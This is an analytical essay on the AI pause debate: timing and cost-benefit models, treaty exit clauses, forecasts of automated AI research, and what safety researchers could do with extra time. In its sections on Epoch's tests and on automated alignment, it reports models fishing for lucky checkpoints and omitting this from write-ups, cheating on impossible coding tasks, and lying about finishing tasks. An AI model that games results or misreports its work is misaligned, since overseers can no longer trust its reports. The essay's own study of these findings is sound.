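These risk figures are judgements rather than measurements, and Gan doesn't estimate how much lost service would be worth a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Still, most people would give up 13% of five years of AI services for a fall in risk that large. Lost growth is a serious objection mainly for people who think the starting risk is low or that extra time would do little to reduce it.

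The third cost comes from other dangers. Bostrom notes that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to existing AI and to risks unrelated to AI, which more advanced systems could help with. He also expects that systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. This is a reason not to wait long once such systems exist, but an earlier halt would prevent companies from building them.

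### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Everyone alive will die without a great medical advance, so he asks how much risk they should accept for the chance of a much longer life. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not those of people who might be born later.

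In the simplest version of his model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Building it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

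This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, however, because safety research may lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

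Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. Someone who starts with a danger of 50% should then wait 9.4 years for it to fall to 18.6%.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The delays in brackets are calculated with a 3% discount rate, meaning that each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before it.

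| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

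The longest delays mostly make sense when safety research is slow. Fast research is finished quickly, and very slow research may not be worth waiting for. Discounting future benefits favours delay because most of the benefits of a successful launch are centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, life after a successful launch is worth only 1.8 times as much as life before it, instead of 35 times.

Other assumptions change the delays without removing the pattern. With discounting and a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops from 2.6 years to none if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. It rises again to about a year if people also value extra years less the more they already have. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Effective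 anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would favour a later one, since most people could then wait decades.

Bostrom's model assumes a constant yearly risk of death of 1/40, so 2.5% of people die in the first year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. Real deaths come mostly late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual rate in the formula, someone whose starting risk from AI is 20% and falls by 10% a year should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, even within Bostrom's framework, the case for waiting is stronger than his table suggests.

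Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards systems capable of becoming superintelligent and then, once researchers have the real system to study, pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still takes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

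### How much do future people count?

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, though he gave them great weight in 2003, when he argued that even very long delays in technology could be best for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. A delay would take away living people's chance of a long life, but extinction would do that and also prevent all future generations from existing.

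A simpler calculation than Bostrom's makes the effect of this choice visible. Suppose that superintelligence would save everyone alive if it went well, that it would kill everyone if it went badly, and that waiting doesn't reduce the number of people who eventually live. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

g × p × (1 + w) > d

Here p is the remaining risk, g is the fraction of it that a year of safety research removes, and d is the share of living people who die each year, set at 1% to allow for ageing. The weight w is how much all future people matter relative to everyone now alive, so 0 means they don't count and 9 means they matter nine times as much.

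If the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, the first year of research removes 2 percentage points. For someone who counts only living people, waiting that year saves an expected 2% of them and loses 1%, so it is worthwhile. In the eighth year the gain would be 0.96%, less than the loss, so this person would wait seven years. The table gives the acceptable delay for other values.

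| Yearly fall in risk | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | 69 years | 183 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 14 years | 29 years | 51 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |

How fast research reduces the risk is a factual question, though nobody yet knows the answer. The weight w is a value judgement, so no experiment could prove that it should be 0 or 99, and two people with identical forecasts could disagree about it for ever. How much their disagreement matters depends on how fast research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every year, the choice of w changes the acceptable delay only from 4 years to 10. If research removes only 2% of the risk a year, the choice changes it from no delay to nearly two centuries.

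Even a person who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason to stop waiting eventually, because something else might destroy humanity first. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting stops lowering the total risk once another year of safety research removes less than 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. In the middle row, that happens after 29 years, with a 1% AI risk remaining. Binder (2021) studied this trade-off for humanity as a whole in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

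Some defenders of the person-affecting view point out that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and often care little about foreigners alive today. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't settle how much weight future people should get. A pause advocate who gives future generations full weight will find Bostrom's case for short delays unconvincing even if every number in his model is right.

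### Could a temporary halt last for ever?

All these calculations assume that somebody will launch superintelligence once waiting stops being worthwhile. Matthew Barnett questioned that assumption in the 2023 debate on the EA Forum. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but argued that an indefinite pause would do more harm than good and that a brief one could become indefinite. He took no strong position on how likely that was.

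David Manheim replied that he did want strong restrictions to last indefinitely, but only on systems that nobody had rigorously shown to be safe. Research would continue, and experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned more, much as a ban on nuclear tests need not stop laboratory work that leads to better power stations. Barnett answered that a moratorium ordinarily means nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. They disagree partly about words and partly about whether any powerful system could ever meet Manheim's standard. If none could, permanent safety rules would amount to a permanent ban.

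Bostrom describes how a halt might become permanent without anyone intending it. People discount the near future steeply, like a swimmer who always wants one more minute before getting into cold water, so they may decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives. Even if nobody is this inconsistent, the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to delay for a few more decades. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reasons to delay have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, so he worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing.

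Pause advocates therefore face a trade-off between how long a pause can last and the risk that it never ends. A company that stops on its own, as Irving proposes, will start again if its rivals keep going, so its pause can't last long and can hardly become permanent. A tightly enforced worldwide treaty could last for decades, but for the same reason it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

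wolajacy fears economic collapse more than bureaucratic delay. On this account, AI progress depends on two things, the steady improvement of computer chips and the rapid growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest disappear. Only the improvement in chips would remain.

This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If investment fell to a tenth of its former level and the cost of computing halved every two years, then within seven years the smaller budget would buy as much computing as the old one had. Earlier AI winters, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, also ended. A treaty that restricted chips as well as AI models could make recovery much slower, but then investors' loss of confidence wouldn't be the main cause of the delay.

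Grace finds the fear of permanence hard to understand. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will remember it and want to start again. Grace compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. To Grace, people with this fear seem to think that today's society, unlike future ones, can make decisions, so they accept huge downsides to have the decision made now. Grace also considers over-regulation a tiny danger compared with stopping too little, and adds that badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident.

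Grace has a good answer to the idea that humanity would forget about AI or lose interest in it, but that answer is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which people remember AI and keep choosing to wait. The halt is working if they wait because they have learned that superintelligence is still too dangerous, but by Bostrom's standards it has failed if they wait because they are comfortable and the people who needed the cures have died.

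Some advocates would also be content with a very long halt. In the plan for a global pause, for example, Alexander includes the option of "fortifying" it so that it can last indefinitely. Advocates who promise that a pause would be temporary therefore don't speak for everyone who campaigns for one.

### Designing a way out

A treaty could specify how the halt would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute used to train an AI model. Governments would raise the cap in stages as they met agreed conditions. Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines the circumstances in which the whole treaty ends. Most set out how an individual country may leave.

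Finke judges seven options by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, or how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough. The next is sovereignty, a government's freedom to change its mind. Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that the condition has been met, and precedent is how well similar terms have worked in earlier treaties. The ratings are Finke's qualitative judgements.

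| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
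| Conditions for a new body to specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, gets a high rating for accuracy. It is also hard to define. A panel of experts could judge it, but governments might reject a panel that is more or less cautious than they are. A practical test could replace the panel, though tests can mislead. Finke cites a trial in which professional testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

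People would also try to manipulate the outcome. AI companies would work to satisfy the letter of any condition, whether or not their systems were safe. If the treaty required a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause one.

Finke recommends combining several of the options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any country could withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. Four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a country could respond before an outsider overtook it.

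This design largely removes the risk that a treaty would become permanent by accident, because governments would have to act to keep it going and any of them could leave. Past treaties suggest that they would use that freedom. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. No government has withdrawn from the ban on biological weapons since it took effect in the 1970s, perhaps because few think they need such weapons. Superintelligence would offer far greater rewards than biological weapons do, so a halt on developing it seems more likely to break down early than to last for ever.

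A fixed date would ease wolajacy's worry too, since investors could plan for the end of the halt. But Finke sees this preparation as a weakness, because companies confident of an early restart could prepare for a sudden push and undo some of the benefit (a version of the compute overhang problem).

If voters come to hate the idea of superintelligence, governments could keep renewing a halt despite an exit clause. An exit clause also can't satisfy both sides about what should happen if the experts still disagree when the term runs out. Under Finke's plan, a failure to agree could let development resume while AI was still dangerous. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the prohibition would continue until scientists and the public were ready to lift it, which might never happen. Grace's view of the stakes favours the Institute's arrangement, and wolajacy's favours Finke's.

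## How soon is dangerous AI expected, and when should a halt begin?

The right date to start a halt depends partly on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Much of the disagreement about timelines is over whether AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips would keep speeding up that research for long.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil expect

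In the discussion that Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

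Erdil traces the difference to the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Better AI systems use the chips more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems. If this loop continues long enough, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too thin to justify high confidence.

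Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will automate the whole process of AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate greatly afterwards. Today's models need enormous amounts of data to learn, but he expects such weaknesses to disappear quickly once research has sped up.

In this loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and each doubling takes 50% more research than the last. If the speed of research depends only on the number of researchers, each doubling takes three-quarters (1.5 ÷ 2) as long as the one before.

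But researchers also need chips for their experiments. If researchers and experiments matter equally, twice as many researchers with the same chips produce only √2, or 1.41, times as much research. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 1.41, or 1.06, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Only researchers matter | Experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
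| Second | 9 months | 12.7 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 15.2 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 20.4 months |
| All ten together | 3.8 years | 13.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If progress depends only on researchers, the last five doublings take less than nine months in total, which is the kind of explosion Kokotajlo fears. If it depends equally on experiments, progress continues but never speeds up. The actual pace may fall between the two, since many experiments also need less computing power when software is more efficient.

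### Can AI do the research yet?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group chose a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same problem those researchers had solved, but not their solution. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one AI chip running for 3,000 hours, and had to beat a strong existing method.

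Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's omitted them.

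Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training but still fell short of its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without naming it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question of each of two research papers that were not yet public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission, and gave it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

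The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours both had given up their most ambitious aims. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

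These tests are good evidence that an AI company could not have replaced its researchers with the models of summer 2026. But together they cover only three research problems, and the graders in the second study had already reached their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The companies also have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. Still, newer public models haven't closed the gap in ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

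Neither test measures how much faster human researchers work when AI does the engineering for them. The speedup could be large, because the researchers can supply the judgement that the agents lacked.

### How much faster is research already?

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research AI does. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Anthropic's model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

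By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but the 26% figure doesn't show how important that work is. A company could automate most of its tasks and still depend on people for the few decisions about which experiments are worth running. Using Claude to rate Claude is also a weak check, especially since the models in Epoch's test exaggerated their achievements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.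 The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were.

METR, the testing group, measured results instead of tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions. The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

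Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

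A change in technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on three of the four measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

If AI assistance has doubled the pace, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this increase from METR's result. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers and experiments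 count equally in this model, as in the right-hand column of the table above, so researchers' output must have increased by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easier discoveries are gone. Anthropic staff have informally reported an increase of about twelve times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had forecast. A simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. The same calculation offers Erdil some support, because it implies that a tenfold increase in researchers' output has only doubled the pace of progress, which is what a shortage of chips for experiments would produce.

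METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Its result should shorten most people's timelines, and it surprised some of METR's staff. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the result doesn't settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil over whether research on fixed compute would keep accelerating through many further doublings, because it shows a doubling over one year in a company whose compute was also growing.

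### Why short timelines cut both ways

Short timelines make a halt more urgent, but they also leave less time to arrange one. If governments could negotiate a treaty in two years, it would take effect at the start of 2029. Erdil's forecast gives it about an 80% chance of taking effect before AI surpasses every human expert, and Kokotajlo's gives it less than 50%. In the earlier inequality, short timelines raise p, the risk without a halt, and lower f, the chance of achieving one.

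Incrementalists see this as a reason to do work that companies can use immediately, such as better monitoring of their current models. A theory of alignment that takes ten years to develop is of little use if superintelligence arrives in two. Someone with Erdil's median of 2040 can justify spending years on basic theory or on groundwork for a treaty.

Pause advocates can instead conclude that Kokotajlo's forecast isn't a fixed deadline, because he expects humans to lose control only if the companies don't slow down substantially. A halt in the United States would give negotiators more time, which is why the AI Futures Project wants the halt first and the treaty afterwards. The objection that a treaty would take too long is much weaker against this plan than against one that lets companies continue during the talks.

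Despite their disagreement, neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil thinks the gap between 20% and 50% is huge, and both think the world needs a plan that makes sense in either case. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. Better relations would help whether superintelligence is two years away or fourteen.

### The case for waiting

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One reason is that he sees a roughly 80% chance that no AI will surpass all human experts in the next two years. Patel's subtitle for the discussion suggests another: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that paused AI before most voters saw the danger might end the pause at the first serious complaint about lost jobs or foreign competition. Winning support for a second pause might then be much harder.

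A halt that stopped all progress for two years would postpone superintelligence by two years whether it began in 2027 or 2035, so an early halt would not be wasted merely because the danger was still far away. Erdil's position therefore also requires that either people would use the time better later or a halt now would make a later one less likely.

Supporters of a late pause, including Alexander in "Plan C" and Bostrom, argue that waiting would give researchers more informative models to study. Stopping late makes sense if the pause can't last long, provided the people in charge can recognise the right moment and are still able to stop.

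The more safety researchers would learn by waiting for later models, the less likely a later pause has to be for waiting to make sense. Suppose a pause can last only six months, and six months of safety research on later models is worth three times as much as six months on today's. If the early pause is certain to happen, waiting is better only if the later pause has more than a one-in-three chance of happening in time. If the later research is worth ten times as much, anything above a one-in-ten chance is enough. Someone who thinks today's models are nearly as informative as later ones should pause now unless they are almost sure they can pause later.

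### Would anyone recognise the moment?

A conditional pause begins when measurements show signs of danger in a model, so its start doesn't depend on guessing the date. People who disagree about timelines can accept the same rule, since the pause would begin early if Kokotajlo is right and late if Erdil is.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a condition has been met. Its responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to tie development to safeguards, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that a company passes this threshold when its models are improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

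Problems appeared before anyone was close to the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

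Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had already passed it.

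METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, the sixteen weeks between those dates were equivalent to about seven months of earlier progress. The review went no further than "plausible", even though METR's staff had seen private data that few outsiders see.

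Supporters of conditional pauses have a reasonable defence, because the threshold was meant as an early warning and METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company can cross such a threshold without noticing and still have time to stop. Embedded evaluators, who would be at the company all the time, might also notice the crossing sooner than a team that visits for eleven weeks.

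Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly more dangerous AI follows. Christiano thinks it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. A sixteen-week delay would be tolerable if such AI were twelve months away but disastrous if it were three. Developers could allow for this by stopping at an earlier warning sign, but the earlier they stop, the less they gain from waiting for more informative models.

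Companies also need to agree on how to respond to a measurement. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind lists its own thresholds for automated research as not reached. FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that the company will report crossing one by late 2027. Companies that follow their own rules could therefore stop at very different times. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic wants the world to keep the option of a verified pause by several leading companies but wouldn't commit to stopping alone, so a warning at one company might not lead any company to stop.

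### Christiano's case for an earlier pause

Christiano worries instead that companies that wait might recognise the danger and still be unable to stop. In the interview with Patel, he argues that they should pause algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building AI) until they can protect their models and research secrets. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, not stating company policy.

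Christiano's argument concerns what would happen during a rapid acceleration. Suppose a company builds a very powerful system, sees that it is behaving dangerously and delays its release. With present security, someone would probably steal the system or the methods for making it, and China could then continue from the same point. The company would have lost its lead and, as a result, its freedom to slow down. He expects that slowing down in the middle of such an acceleration would be "very costly and painful".

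Amodei and others make a common argument for continuing, that a halt would let an authoritarian state catch up. Christiano fears instead that continuing without good security would let that state steal the most advanced AI at the worst possible time. Pausing first would leave less to steal while companies improved their defences.

His proposal also bears on the dispute over whether AI can accelerate its own development on existing chips. If it can, a treaty that limits only training compute would leave much of the danger in place, because companies could keep improving their methods. If Erdil is right that progress depends heavily on more compute, limits on compute would reduce the danger more, and a pause in algorithmic research would be less urgent.

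An early pause of this kind could make a later one possible. Companies with secure models would be freer to stop when they saw danger, so a late pause would be more likely to succeed. Someone who, like Alexander, hopes to pause at the last moment might therefore support Christiano's pause as preparation, provided it didn't use up the lead they were counting on.

How long the pause would last is much less clear. If companies could fix their security in a few months, even someone with Erdil's timelines might think the delay worthwhile. If it took five years, they would be accepting a long halt while less careful rivals could continue. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's condition more broadly, with the pause lasting until both security and alignment are ready. Alignment could take far longer, and nobody can yet say how researchers would know they had finished.

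## What would safety researchers do with more time?

A halt makes AI safer mainly through the research that people finish before it ends, so much of the disagreement about its value is about how alignment research advances. If researchers mainly need time, they could use a halt to make progress without waiting for stronger models. But if they learn most from experiments on ever stronger models, a halt would deprive them of those experiments.

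### Belrose's case for stronger models

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for the 2023 EA Forum debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback loops. Researchers watch how a system behaves, correct a fault and look again, because hardly anyone gets a complex system right the first time. Belrose argued that a pause would break this loop by restricting researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well.

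Belrose cited as evidence the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought they had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring on another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become widely accepted because no experiment can refute them.

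Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the techniques Belrose praises, is a good counterexample. People compare a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they prefer. This helped turn hard-to-control language models into useful assistants. Patel credits Christiano with inventing the technique at OpenAI, and Christiano and his colleagues published it in 2017, after trying it on video games and simulated robots. So toy experiments produced one of the field's most useful tools three years before GPT-3, although nobody could see how useful it was until large language models existed.

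Christiano had also argued against waiting. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits a 2016 post in which he considered AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. A critic commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* added that if alignment research needs larger models, even a slowdown that governments carried out well would be bad.

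The history Belrose describes compares research without capable models to research with them. Researchers would keep today's models during a halt in 2026, so that history is weak evidence about its effects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29% of samples. These results partly support Belrose, because researchers who still had only GPT-4, released in 2023, would have learned much less about such faults. But they also count against her, since GPT-4's good behaviour was evidently a poor guide to how its successors would behave.

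Belrose also thought researchers had a great advantage over anyone trying to shape a human mind, because they can read and change every number inside a model. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, since such a plan does nothing to earn the model a good score. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider the same numbers effectively opaque. In their view, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust it by hand to give it a particular goal. If they are right, researchers mainly need to understand models better, and they could work on that by studying the models they already have.

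### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei says that anyone proposing a slowdown in 2023 faced the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

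This reasoning supports a halt about as well as it supports pacing, because researchers can study existing models whether or not companies are training new ones. It removes one of the main objections to a pause, so Amodei has to rely on his other arguments against one.

The comparison with bacteria may also apply to today's models, if superintelligence differs from them as much as they differ from the models of 2023. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows several levels of difficulty for alignment. At the easy end, developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, and an extra year with current models could achieve a great deal. That year would achieve less if the dangerous faults are hard to detect or don't exist yet.

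Some people doubt that more experiments like today's would be enough at any speed. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes the current method as "iterative empiricism", in which researchers see a problem, try an obvious solution and repeat with the next generation. Safeguards that work when each generation is only slightly stronger may fail once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The essay instead proposes deep conceptual work, which has historically taken individual thinkers decades. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, has a different reason to care little about access to frontier models. He expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the human brain's, which he thinks is more powerful than language models and works differently.

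### How much time is enough?

| Source | Extra time | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | One or two years | Could greatly reduce the risk |
| Lifland | Many years | Needed to make the risk very small |
| Scher and colleagues | Five years | Might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough |
| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Time to develop proper safeguards |

None of these judgements rests on a measured rate of progress. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody knows how long alignment will take, governments should prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the problem proved easier than expected. They also want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, problems that would remain even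 if researchers solved alignment quickly.

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. If the risk starts at 25% and research halves it every year, it falls to about 6% after two years, a great reduction, but takes 4.6 years to reach 1%. In that case, Amodei's and Lifland's statements could both be true. If research removes only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the risk is still 16% after two years and takes more than 14 years to reach 1%.

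It is also unclear whether pacing would provide even one extra year. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. It estimates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration, and that the company's six-week delay to a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. But without an extension, these measures would give researchers far less time than he says they need.

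### The plan to automate alignment research

A short delay could be enough if AI systems did most of the safety research. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research would help a lot, because developers need time at each stage to make sure the next one is safe, and AI could do more of this work in the same number of months.

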